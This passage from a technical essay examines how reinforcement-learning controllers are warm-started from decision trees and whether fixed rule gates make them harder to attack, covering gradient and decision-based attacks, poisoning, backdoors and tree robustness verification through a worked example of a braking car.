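and the probability of moving right is about 0.32. The printed example omits the softmax, and so does the step-by-step algorithm in the appendix.

The omission affects how closely the new network follows the expert. With a softmax and the initial leaf weights, even a certain test gives the recommended action a probability of only 0.73 when there are two actions, and about 0.06 when there are 44, as in one of the StarCraft tasks below. The network would follow the tree only loosely until training increased the leaf weights.

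PPO training can change every weight, cutoff and leaf. For example, the gradient for a cutoff is $\partial D/\partial c = -\alpha D(1-D)$, which is never exactly zero unless $\alpha$ is zero. If braking early lowers the car's reward, training may move the braking cutoff from 10 m to 7 m. It may also give closing speed a weight in a test that did not use it before. Silva and Gombolay compared saved copies of their networks with the starting versions and found that the policies moved away from the original rules throughout training.

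#### Adding new tests

A tree with a few tests can express only simple behaviour, so a ProLoNet can also grow. The program keeps a second, deeper copy, in which a random test with two random leaves replaces each original leaf. The shallow copy chooses the actions, and both copies train after each episode. The program then compares the entropy $H$ of the leaves, a measure of how evenly a leaf spreads its weight over the actions. It replaces a shallow leaf with the deeper test and leaves if

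$$H(\ell) > H(\ell_1) + H(\ell_2) + 0.1.$$

A leaf split evenly between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit. Two new leaves split 0.95 to 0.05 have about 0.29 bits each, so the program would adopt them. (The paper's own example uses leaves split 0.9 to 0.1. Their entropies add up to 0.94 bits, which narrowly misses once the margin of 0.1 is included.)

#### Results with expert rules

One author wrote trees for cart-pole, lunar landing, the full game of StarCraft II, and a StarCraft II mini-game in which the player finds and kills enemy units called zerglings. The comparison included ordinary networks, networks with memory, a ProLoNet with random starting values, and the hand-written rules on their own. It also included two other methods that used the same expert rules, LOKI and DJINN. LOKI trains a network to imitate the rules, then switches to reinforcement learning. DJINN uses the tree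 to lay out the network's connections but does not copy its rules.

The full game showed the largest benefit. After 5,000 episodes, Silva and Gombolay's ProLoNet was the only agent that had won a game against even the easiest built-in opponent. Its win rate against that opponent rose from 14% before training to 100%, and its win rate against the "hard" opponent rose from 10.7% to 26%. Training for this game also discarded any update that lowered the chance of winning, so these results reflect a safeguard that many warm starts lack.

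Silva and Gombolay also tested starting trees that contained errors, which they introduced by randomly reversing the signs of roughly 5%, 10% or 15% of the weights, cutoffs and leaf values. The table gives the average total reward in thousands.

| Starting point | Cart-pole | Lunar landing | Zerglings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tree, with growth | 449 | 86 | 8.9 |
| Expert tree, without growth | 415 | 49 | 8.8 |
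| Random values | 401 | 55 | −1.3 |
| About 5% reversed | 426 | 50 | 5.1 |
| About 10% reversed | 369 | 45 | 5.9 |
| About 15% reversed | 424 | 45 | 4.1 |

In the zergling game, partly wrong rules were much better than none, but training did not fully make up for the errors. Cart-pole is easy enough to learn without good rules, and its scores did not fall steadily as the errors increased. Growth made almost no difference in the zergling game. It seems to have helped with lunar landing, although the margins of error were wide (86 ± 33 against 49 ± 20).

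#### Rules from untrained people

Another experiment tested whether the rules have to come from an expert. Fifteen people, mostly computer science students, wrote rules for two drones that had to stay above two moving wildfires. In a session of about 45 minutes, they built their trees from ready-made checks such as "if Fire 1 is to my west". The reward was the negative distance to the fires, so scores closer to zero are better.

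Before training, the participants' trees had a median score of −23, against −87 for a ProLoNet initialized with random values. Training raised the medians to −7.9 and −52, so the participants' trees scored better untrained than the random network did after training. The differences between the two were statistically significant both before and after training.

### The drop when learning begins

A good starting policy can get worse as soon as reinforcement learning begins. Many algorithms train two networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. A tree can supply the actor's behaviour but not the critic's estimates. Uchendu and colleagues trained an actor to a medium level of performance, then continued training with a new, randomly initialised critic. The actor's performance fell because it adjusted to the critic's wrong early estimates.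 ProLoNets are exposed to the same problem because the expert supplies only actions, so their critic starts as a copy of the actor.

Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus (2022), in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such drops to critics that assign high values to actions the starting policy never tried. They warn that the drop may make a robot unsafe. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) reports that the drop is still often observed early in further training.

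One remedy is to let the starting policy gather fresh experience before any updates begin. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this makes early updates less likely to overwrite what the policy already does well. The wait can be short, as in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), where a new critic's warm-up lasted only 0.5% of training. Letting the critic influence the actor even during the warm-up generally improved later results.

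*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how long the drop in performance lasts. Across 24 runs, the policy took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its starting level, and the slowest run took 38,000. If the example car made ten decisions per second, 12,000 steps would be 20 minutes of driving below its original standard. The paper suggests keeping the old policy as a fallback during this period. It studied policies learned from recorded data, but a network that starts from a tree and trains with a poor critic faces the same problem.

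### Teaching the network without changing the tree

A designer can avoid overwriting the tree by keeping it separate from the network. The simplest way is to have the network imitate the tree first, as LOKI does. In Silva and Gombolay's experiments, LOKI imitated the rules for 200 to 1,000 episodes, depending on the task. It matched but did not surpass the expert rules in the zergling game, and it won no full games of StarCraft. With this method, the network learns the tree's decisions only for the situations that came up during imitation.

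#### Rules that overrule the network in training

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the rules intervene while the network learns. A DQN network proposes an action. If the action breaks a rule, the program rejects it with probability

$$P_t = p_0 \gamma^t$$

and picks a random action that the rules allow. In this formula, $\gamma$ is the rate at which the rules fade. For rules meant only to speed up learning, $p_0$ was 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.8, so the probability of rejection is about 0.11 at $t = 10$ and 0.01 at $t = 20$. The paper describes this as fading over the course of training. In its printed algorithm, however, $t$ starts again with every game, so the rules would affect only the opening moves of each one.

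In Breakout, where the rule was to move the paddle towards the ball, the network reached a given reward in 32% less time and earned 108% more reward in a fixed time. In Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly between pipes, it took 20% less time and earned 8% more reward.

Safety rules use $\gamma = 1$, so they never fade. In a small grid world, a single rule forbade steps into a trap, which carried a 600-point penalty, and the agent never fell into a trap during training. Zhang, Gao and colleagues also found that some rules became unnecessary because the network had learned to follow them. Switching those rules off could still be risky, because a network that follows a rule in normal play can break it when an attacker alters its inputs.

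*Decision Theory-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fast Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method, but "DT-guided" here refers to decision theory, not decision trees. A hand-written formula scores each action, and the formula's influence on the network's choice falls from full weight to zero during training.

#### Letting the tree make the first moves

In Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, a fixed guide acts for the first $h$ steps of each episode, and the learning policy acts for the rest. At first, $h$ covers almost the whole episode. Whenever the combined performance of the guide and the learning policy reaches a set threshold, the program reduces $h$, until the learning policy acts alone. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the effect as replacing the task's normal starting states with easier ones.

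With the 20-step lock, a guide that can reach the last step leaves the learner two actions to try. Once the learner knows the right one, the guide stops a step earlier, which adds only two more actions to try. The whole lock takes a few dozen attempts instead of a million. Uchendu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the guide visits the states that the best policy would visit, even without choosing the best actions there, the experience needed grows as a power of the task's length instead of exponentially.

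A tree would qualify as a guide, since the method accepts any policy that performs better than random, including a hand-written script. The guides in the experiments, however, were learned. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up any object, and the researchers supplied only 20 demonstrations. Imitation alone succeeded 19% of the time, and a standard learning algorithm with the demonstrations in its memory never succeeded. The same algorithm with an imitation-trained guide reached 91%. With 20,000 demonstrations, all the methods scored between 92% and 95%, so the guide helped most when demonstrations were scarce.

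Choosing the handover time at random worked almost as well as reducing it step by step. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from starting the learner in useful states, whatever their order.

### Removing the rules after training

Some recent work uses rules in training so that the finished network can do without them. One example is H²RL, presented in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026). Logical rules choose among small policies for subtasks such as "climb up", and a gate mixes the resulting actions with those of a network that is learning at the same time. The network then continues alone with ordinary reinforcement learning. H²RL is similar to a tree-based warm start but not an example of one, because its rules are not a decision tree and its subtask policies are already trained.

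In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player's goal is to climb several floors and rescue a young kangaroo, but ordinary networks learned to stay in a corner and punch enemies for points. Without the rules, DQN never reached the second floor. A DQN network trained on games played using the rules reached the fourth floor in every test, while the rules alone reached it only 30% of the time. After further training, the main version of H²RL scored about 131,800, and PPO scored about 14,600. In the submarine game Seaquest, the networks from the rule-based stage scored lower than ordinary networks with all three learning algorithms tested, possibly because the rules or subtask policies were poorly designed.

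Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, remove a safety rule before deployment. Their method uses a control barrier function, a formula $h(q)$ that is positive when the robot's position $q$ is safe and zero at the boundary. During training, a shield replaces any unsafe velocity with the closest velocity $v$ that satisfies

$$\nabla h(q)^\top v \ge -\kappa\, h(q),$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The condition allows the robot to approach the boundary only at a speed proportional to its remaining distance. If the example car used $h = \text{gap} - 10$ and $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, it could close at up to 10 m/s when the gap was 30 m, and not at all when the gap was 10 m.

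During training, the full method also penalizes the network for unsafe proposals and for those that need a large correction. Yang and colleagues tested the resulting policies on 1,000 simulated navigation problems, in which a robot had to reach a goal without hitting a wall or an obstacle.

| What training included | Success with the shield | Success without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
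| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the shield was removed, the network trained with a shield alone did worse than one that had never had a shield. It had received no penalty for proposing unsafe actions and had come to depend on the shield's corrections. Adding the penalty largely fixed this, but failures still rose from 1.0% to 7.3% without the shield. A humanoid robot trained by the full method avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a shield, so the approach also works outside simulation. The navigation tests did not include an attack, but they did randomly disturb the robot's motion, which reduced the unshielded success rate only slightly, to 91.7%.

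### What this means for security

The case for fixed rules depends on the rules staying the same and still acting when the attack comes. A trained ProLoNet fails the first condition. Its cutoffs may have moved, and its tests may respond to inputs that the expert left out. Its smooth tests also give an attacker something that an ordinary tree does not, a usable gradient with respect to the inputs:

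$$\nabla_x D = \alpha D(1-D)\,w$$

FGSM can therefore work on a ProLoNet directly. Suppose the true gap is 7 m and an attacker adds 2 m to the reading. Under the original rule, the car still brakes because 9 m is under 10 m. In the smooth version with $\alpha = 1$, the value of the test falls from 0.95 to 0.73, and without a softmax, the probability that this test makes the car brake also falls. Smoothing can also help the defender near a cutoff. If the true gap is 9 m, the same attack stops the original rule from making the car brake, but lowers the smooth value only from 0.73 to 0.27.

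Imitation, jump starts, H²RL and CBF-RL fail the second condition if the designer removes the rules before deployment, which is how these methods are meant to be used. The deployed controller is then a neural network, open to the same attacks as other learned policies. It may have learned from the decision tree to brake at distances below 10 m, but nothing forces it to do so when its input is false. The argument from fixed rules therefore does not apply to this network, even if the tree used to train it was good.

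A warm start also gives an attacker a new way to poison training, because altering the starting rules can influence everything that follows. Uchendu and colleagues note that a hostile guide can make learning slower than random exploration, for example by standing still in a maze. Silva and Gombolay acknowledge that their method could start an agent off worse than random, but they expect training to overcome this in simple tasks. That is less certain in harder tasks, since random errors in the starting rules still lowered the zergling score after training, and an attacker would choose the errors more carefully. A person can at least check a short hand-written tree before training starts, which is much harder with a neural network guide.

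A designer can use the same tree for both purposes by starting the network from one copy and keeping another as a gate or shield. For the example car, the first copy could become a ProLoNet whose braking distance changes during training, while the second still brakes at 10 m. Only the second copy is a fixed decision tree, and it has to remain connected to the brakes after training ends.

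## The argument that fixed rules resist manipulation

The argument that a fixed decision tree makes a controller harder to manipulate, if the tree stays connected after training, rests on four premises. The rules have no gradient for an attacker to follow. They use only a few inputs, whose meaning people understand. They are not learned, so an attacker can't corrupt them by tampering with training. And the more decisions the tree makes, the fewer an attacker can influence through the network. Each premise is partly true, but each has a weakness that a capable attacker can exploit.

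### Who makes the claim

Few papers claim that a fixed tree itself resists manipulation. Most make the claim about a larger system that contains rules, and they tested different things.

*Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (2024) comes close to this argument when it concludes that its computer-network defender, built from a behaviour tree with learned parts, is "robust to adaptive cyber-attacks". The agent faced attacks in a simulated network, but stopping intruders is its ordinary job, and resisting an attacker who feeds it false readings is a different problem. The tree was also learned, by a program that found its structure using an abstract version of the task.

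The word "adaptive" can mislead here. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) describes behaviour-tree defenders from 2024 and 2025 that change their defence when the attacker switches from one fixed strategy to another. Those defenders were designed for attackers that never gain new kinds of action. Potteiger and colleagues added two new kinds, one of them a stealthy exploit that monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%, and they write that existing defenders are not robust to the strategies these make possible. In security research, an adaptive attack is even more demanding, because its designer knows the defence and builds the attack to defeat it.

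*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* criticizes earlier defenders for lacking structural limits on their responses and for being vulnerable to ambiguous or adversarial inputs. Its system lets a learned policy take only steps that a graph permits. The graph comes from a causal model fitted to past network data, so the limits were not written by hand, though they may be fixed during operation.

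Two other projects did attack their own systems. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) searches for attacks on a learned controller, builds a detector from the ones that succeed, and switches to a backup policy whenever the detector reports danger. This resembles a gate, but the detector depends on which attacks the researchers found. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) protects language-model agents rather than controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Its rules filter what the agents exchange, for example by blocking government identifiers. In a travel-planning test with 24 attacks, at most two succeeded against any version of the rules. Without the rules, 83.3% of the attacks on privacy and 50.0% of those on security succeeded. Software derived these rules from demonstrations, so this result is also about learned rules.

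Other papers use "robust" to mean something other than resistance to attackers. *BlendRL* (2024), which trains symbolic and neural policies together, tested whether its agents cope with changes to the environment. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that policies made of many learned trees withstood random input noise much better than neural networks did. Withstanding random noise is only weak evidence that a policy can withstand an attack, as the Hopper results of Zhang and colleagues showed. *Design of an Autonomous Cyber Defence Agent using Hybrid AI models* (Loevenich, Adler and Lopes, 2024) combines deep reinforcement learning, language models and rules to defend a network better, but that goal does not require the agent itself to resist deception.

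The argument for fixed rules depends mostly on reasoning, because none of these tests measured how much a hand-written tree protects a learned policy from someone altering its inputs. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that researchers had paid "little to no attention" to the security of systems that mix symbolic and learned parts, and warned that the symbolic parts raise security issues of their own. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studied adversarial bystanders in StarCraft and driving, leaves attacks on rule-based methods to future work.

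### Three meanings of "less exposed"

A controller may be less exposed because attackers have fewer ways to attack it, because a given attack is less likely to succeed, or because the worst attack does less damage. A design change can improve one of these and worsen another.

If the designer of the example car gives the braking rule its own radar, attackers have one more sensor to tamper with. However, as long as the radar reading is correct, a manipulated network can no longer drive the car into the vehicle ahead at short range, so the worst loss from fooling the network alone is smaller. Likewise, a controller that an attacker can fool in 20 of 100 attempts, and that loses 1 point each time, is easier to fool than one that fails once in 100 attempts and loses 100 points. But its expected loss per attempt is lower, at 0.2 points compared with 1.

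For the third meaning, worst-case return gives one measure. Safety research often uses another, which keeps harm separate from reward. Write $V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}$ for the expected total safety cost of policy $\pi$ under adversary $\nu$, and $\kappa$ for the most that the designer will accept. The policy is safe within the attacker's limits if

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} \le \kappa \quad \text{for every permitted } \nu.$$

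*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) points out that it is enough to check the adversary that causes the highest cost, since every other permitted adversary causes less. Finding that adversary is the hard part in practice.

People often expect a simple controller to have a milder worst case than a neural network. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, found evidence against this on the pendulum task, where a controller has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. One of their controllers was a short formula from an earlier paper,

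$$a = -7.08\sin\theta - \frac{13.39\sin\theta + 3.12\,\omega}{\cos\theta} + 0.27,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\omega$ is the speed of rotation and $a$ is the turning force. They compared it with a deep network, a network of ten neurons and a formula of their own. They then changed the numerical method that the simulator uses to compute motion, leaving the pendulum itself as it was. The table gives average returns, and values closer to zero are better.

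| Controller | Original simulator | Changed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Network of ten neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Formula of Cyranka and colleagues | −165 | −659 |

The published formula and the deep network had almost equal average returns in the original simulator, so comparing those averages would not have revealed the difference. Cyranka and colleagues also searched for the starting positions with the worst results. Over 1,000 steps in the changed simulator, the worst run they found scored −5,391 for the published formula and −401 for the deep network. In many of the bad runs, the pendulum kept oscillating and never settled upright. They proved mathematically that such cycles can occur under the formula. An adversary who could choose the starting conditions could exploit them.

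The pattern was less clear on a second task, in which a cart has to swing up a pole. With one simulator setting, the deep network's worst run scored about −396,000, compared with −11,200 for the formula's, on a score that also penalized speed. The experiments did not include false sensor readings, and the formulas were not decision trees. Still, the experiments show that a short description does not guarantee a small worst-case loss.

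### Rules offer no gradient to follow

A tree's output is flat, so FGSM has no gradient to follow, but the same is true of some neural networks. *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (2025) applied FGSM to two agents that adjust radiotherapy plans and found that the DQN agent's gradient was almost zero for every input. This doesn't show that DQN is secure, because Huang and colleagues had already defeated DQN agents by smoothing their outputs.

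Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made the general objection in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They studied nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, often without the designers intending it. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of their techniques runs the real system, but uses a smooth approximation of the part that has no usable gradient when computing how to change the input.

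An attacker can find which way to change a decision tree's input by replacing the tree's hard tests with the smooth test used in a ProLoNet. For the car's rule "brake if the gap is under 10 m", the value of the smooth test falls as the gap reading grows, so an attacker who wants to prevent braking increases the reading and then checks the result on the real tree. The direction is obvious without calculus when there is only one test, but the method also gives a direction for a distilled tree with 1,800 nodes.

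Attackers can also work without gradients. The survey by Schott and colleagues cites decision-based attacks, which need to see only the victim's final choice. A typical one starts from an input that produces the wrong choice and moves it step by step towards the true input, keeping only changes that leave the choice wrong. In *AutoAttacker*, Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen use reinforcement learning to find such inputs. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an attack policy that succeeded against several competition-winning power-grid agents, even without access to their networks.

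An attacker can also get around a tree's lack of gradients by training an adversarial policy. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents with no direct part in the victims' task learned to disrupt it through the shared environment. They reduced the victims' winning rate by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios. The victims were learned policies, so these figures do not measure how a tree would perform, but the method does not require a gradient from the victim.

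The best reply is that these attacks take more effort. Searching by trial and error may take thousands of queries, and a car on a real road gives an attacker few chances to try. This argument is reasonable for a large tree with secret cutoffs when the attacker is an outsider, but weaker for the short, readable trees that designers prefer. If an attacker knows that the car has a distance cutoff between 0 and 100 m and can test that rule alone, they can find the cutoff to within 0.1 m in ten attempts by halving the range each time. Anyone who buys the same model of car can make those attempts in private.

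The premise therefore supports the claim that attackers with little knowledge and few attempts are less likely to succeed. It does not limit the worst loss, which by definition allows for an attacker who already knows the cutoffs.

It also affects how designers should test. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) trained policies to respond less to unimportant inputs by penalizing the gradients for those inputs, and reported significant gains in robustness against four attacks. All four use gradients to choose their perturbations. A defence that changes gradients may make a policy steadier or may only make harmful perturbations harder to find, and testers can't tell which from gradient attacks alone. Designers of a hybrid controller would make the same mistake if they ran FGSM through the gate, got a zero gradient whenever the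 tree was acting, and counted those steps as secure.

### Rules read few inputs

FGSM gets its force from adding up tiny changes to many inputs, and a tree node that compares one input with a cutoff $c$ gives it nothing to add up. An attacker who can shift each input by at most $\epsilon$ can reverse the test only if

$$|x_i - c| \le \epsilon$$

Suppose a fixed rule compares a measured gap with a 10 m threshold. The gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 m, and an attacker can shift the reading by up to 2 m. Ignoring exact ties, the attacker can change the result only when the true gap is between 8 and 12 m, which is 4% of the time. The test uses only the gap, so changing other inputs has no effect on it.

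The objection is that an attacker can focus on the few inputs the tree uses. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) describes a version of FGSM that changes a single input. The method ranks the inputs by attacking each one in turn throughout many runs and comparing the effects on reward. *A Framework For Adversarial Analysis Of Decision Support Systems Prior To Deployment* uses a custom strategy game called CyberStrike to rank both the inputs and the moments at which changing them does the most harm. Both methods target learned policies, but the ranking does not require the victim to be a network. If the tree is readable, the attacker can skip most of this work, because the tree's tests list the inputs that matter.

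The 4% figure also holds only if the attacker strikes at random. An attacker driving in front can slow down until the gap is 9 m and then interfere with the reading. An attack that delays the reading can also make it wrong by far more than 2 m.

The premise that a tree's inputs are meaningful also depends on where the tree came from. An engineer writing a tree by hand chooses each input for a reason, whereas a distillation program chooses whatever inputs predict the network's actions. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a PPO network that was trained on a small simulated grid and then copied into a decision tree and a random forest. The copies performed at least as well as the network but could rely on different inputs. A designer who protected only the network's most important sensors could therefore leave sensors that the tree relies on unprotected.

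The strongest reply is that a short list of inputs is practical to protect. The car could measure its gap with both radar and a camera and brake if either reading is under 10 m, so an attacker would have to falsify both to prevent braking. Designers cannot protect 28,224 pixel values in the same way. They can also account for how easy each input is to change. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) describes an algorithm that lets the user specify how far or in which direction an attacker could move each input, then uses those limits when fitting the tree.

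This reply seems right, but it implies that much of the resistance to manipulation comes from the protected sensors. A small network that read the same two measurements would benefit too. The tree also lets designers be certain which inputs need protection, because an input that appears in none of its tests cannot affect its decision.

### Hand-written rules have no training to corrupt

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) describes a simple poisoning attack. Each round of training estimates a direction $g$ in which to adjust the network's weights, and an attacker who controls some of the data tries to turn the estimate towards $-g$, so that training makes the policy worse. Standard TRPO performed well on clean data but failed completely under an adaptive attack of this kind, while a version that filtered out suspicious data still taught a simulated robot to run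 forwards. This attack can't change a decision tree that an engineer wrote from scratch, because the tree isn't trained.

Backdoors are harder to notice, because a backdoored policy behaves well until its trigger appears. In *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vyas (2025) argues that earlier research gave attackers unrealistic access to the whole training process, and demonstrates three attacks that need less access. The first corrupts the component that stores experience during training. The second edits the finished network's weights before deployment and needs no training data. The third uses a hardware fault to flip bits in memory while the agent is running, without altering training or the delivered file.

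In tests on Atari games and simple grid worlds, Vyas's attacks kept normal performance high and got past published methods for cleaning backdoored policies. One defence tries to remove triggers by keeping only patterns that are typical of clean observations. Vyas designed a fully adaptive attack against it, using a trigger that looks like an ordinary part of the environment. Cleaning with that defence also took about four times as long as training usually does. Vyas's own detector instead monitors the neural network's internal activity. On a grid-world task it scored up to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He did not test these methods on vehicles or real computer networks.

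Fixed rules escape only some of these routes. A cutoff that comes from data is open to tampering even if it never changes afterwards. Suppose a designer sets the car's braking distance to the average of ten recorded braking events, which is 10 m. An attacker who slips in two false records of 4 m lowers it to

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 2 \times 4}{12} = 9\ \text{m}.$$

The same concern applies to permitted actions that a program derives from old network logs, and to decision trees learned from pilots' recorded flights. Stored rules may also be open to tampering, as stored weights are. The braking cutoff is a number kept in a file and later in memory, so someone who can alter the neural network's weights there may be able to alter the cutoff too.

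Defenders of fixed rules can answer that a short tree is easy to inspect. A person can read its two braking tests and notice that 10 m has become 9 m. They can also compare the running copy with a trusted original, but that works equally well for a network's weights, and it doesn't help if the original already contains a backdoor. Reading a network with hundreds of thousands of weights would not reveal the backdoor either, so the tree has an advantage here, at least if it is small and a person wrote it.

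That advantage protects the tree and leaves the network beside it exposed. The question for the whole controller is whether a rule can stop the action that a backdoor triggers. Write $a^\dagger$ for the triggered action, $o_r$ for the readings that the rule receives, and $m$ for the mask, which is 0 for a forbidden action. The rule blocks the action if

$$m(o_r, a^\dagger) = 0$$

and no later component can override the rule. The condition can fail because the rule permits the action, or because $o_r$ is itself false.

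In the car with the extra rule against accelerating when the time to collision is under 3 s, a backdoor might make the network accelerate whenever a hidden pattern appears in its readings. If the pattern appears when the time is 2.5 s, the rule blocks the acceleration, whatever caused it. This is the best case for fixed rules, because the designer needs neither to know that the backdoor exists nor to detect its trigger.

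If the car is 300 m from a stationary vehicle and closing at 30 m/s, the time to collision is 10 s, so the rule allows acceleration. The network speeds up to 40 m/s and holds that speed. The braking test triggers at 80 m, but with the braking power assumed earlier, the car needs 100 m to stop. The car crashes even though the rule allowed every action when the network took it. A shield computed from a correct model of braking would have prevented this crash, but it would not prevent harms that its specification leaves out.

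### The more the tree decides, the less remains to attack

The last premise is about quantity. If attacks on the network succeed more often than attacks on the tree, giving the tree more of the decisions should reduce the average success rate. The following numbers are invented to test this. Suppose the tree decides 70% of steps and an attack on it succeeds 10% of the time, while an attack on the network succeeds 60% of the time. An attack at a random moment then succeeds with probability

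$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.25.$$

This is less than half the network's 60%. But an attacker who can tell which part is in control can wait for the network's turn and succeed 60% of the time, the same rate as without the tree. The next table varies the share of steps the tree controls and keeps the other invented numbers. It assumes that the network has the same chance of controlling every step, regardless of what came before.

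| Steps the tree decides | Success at a random step | Success on the network's turn | Average wait for that turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 1 step |
| 70% | 25% | 60% | 3.3 steps |
| 95% | 12.5% | 60% | 20 steps |
| 99% | 10.5% | 60% | 100 steps |

If an attacker can time an attack well, giving the tree a larger share of the decisions only makes the attacker wait longer for one made by the network. That wait can be short, since a car that makes ten decisions per second makes 100 in 10 seconds. The attacker may also be able to try several times. If each attack on the network has a 60% chance of success and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of three succeeds is $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%.

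Research on learned policies suggests that attackers can time their attacks well. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) summarizes an early method that perturbs only the most vulnerable steps. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats choosing the right moment as the key to an attack. Timing also explained most of the harm in the CARLA driving experiment with delayed readings. These attackers had to work out when a network was vulnerable. A known gate in a hybrid makes part of that work unnecessary, because anyone who can estimate the car's gap and closing speed can apply the two braking tests and tell when the network is driving.

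A better version of the premise accounts for how much damage an attack can do at each step. Suppose that a successful attack does 100 points of damage on the steps that the tree decides, because they are the dangerous ones, and only 5 points on the network's steps. An attacker who waits for a network step then does an expected $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ points of damage, and one who waits for a tree step does $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. If the network also controlled the dangerous steps, an attack there would do an expected $0.6 \times 100 = 60$. With these numbers, the tree cuts the largest expected damage from a single attack by a factor of six, even if the attacker chooses the best time to attack.

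This version of the argument holds only if the gate recognises the dangerous steps while under attack. If false readings make the gate assign dangerous steps to the network half the time, and attacks on the network then succeed as often as before, the expected damage rises to $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 100 = 30$ points. Mistakes on the network's steps must also do little damage. The car that accelerated from 300 m away made its harmful mistake while the network was driving, long before the braking rule applied.

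Both versions rest on the assumption that a tree is harder to fool than a network, and the 10% in these examples is also assumed. Vos and Verwer write that ordinary decision trees "suffer from adversarial attacks". If attacks on the tree succeeded 70% of the time, giving the tree 70% of the steps would raise the success rate of random attacks from 60% to 67%.

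## How decision trees are attacked and verified

An attacker can fool a decision tree without a gradient, because the tree's cutoffs show how far each input has to move. If the example car has a true gap of 9.5 m and a closing speed of 4 m/s, the tree brakes because the gap is under 10 m. Adding 0.5 m to the gap reading brings it to 10 m, which is no longer under the cutoff. The time to collision is then 2.5 s, so the reading also passes the second test, and the gate hands control to the network. The network may still slow the car, but the rule no longer forces it to.

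### The distance to the nearest box

The same calculation works for trees of any size. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so the smallest change that alters the decision is the distance to the nearest box with a different action. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, turn this into an exact method. Suppose the box of leaf $i$ covers the range from $l_t^i$ to $r_t^i$ for input $t$. To move an observation $x$ into that box, an attacker has to shift input $t$ by

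$$d_t(x,i) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_t \text{ is already in the range} \\ x_t - r_t^i & \text{if } x_t \text{ is above it} \\ l_t^i - x_t & \text{if } x_t \text{ is below it.} \end{cases}$$

An attacker who may change every input by up to $\epsilon$ can make all these shifts at once, so only the largest one counts. Write $a_i$ for the action at leaf $i$ and $T(x)$ for the tree's action at $x$. The smallest change that alters the action is then

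$$r^* = \min_{i:\,a_i \neq T(x)} \; \max_t \; d_t(x,i).$$

For the car at 9.5 m, the network's box starts at a gap of 10 m and a time to collision of 2 s. The true time is already about 2.4 s, so an attacker only has to increase the gap by 0.5 m to change the tree's decision. An attacker who can alter the gap by at most 0.4 m cannot change it that way. The calculation therefore provides both an attack and a proof that weaker attacks will fail.

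The method assumes that inputs can change independently, which is not quite true of the car, because it computes the time to collision from the other two readings. At 9.5 m and 6 m/s, both tests call for braking. An attacker who can alter only the gap has to add 2.5 m, but one who can alter both readings only needs to add 0.84 m to the gap and subtract 0.84 m/s from the speed, which raises the time to collision to just over 2 seconds (10.34 / 5.16). A designer who checks each sensor separately would miss this combined attack.

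### Attacks on tree classifiers

Most published attacks on trees target classifiers, which assign each input to a category, and often ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. A controller's mistake, unlike a classifier's, changes what the controller observes next, and may reduce its reward a lot or not at all. The results below therefore measure how easily a tree's output changes, but not how much reward a tree controller would lose.

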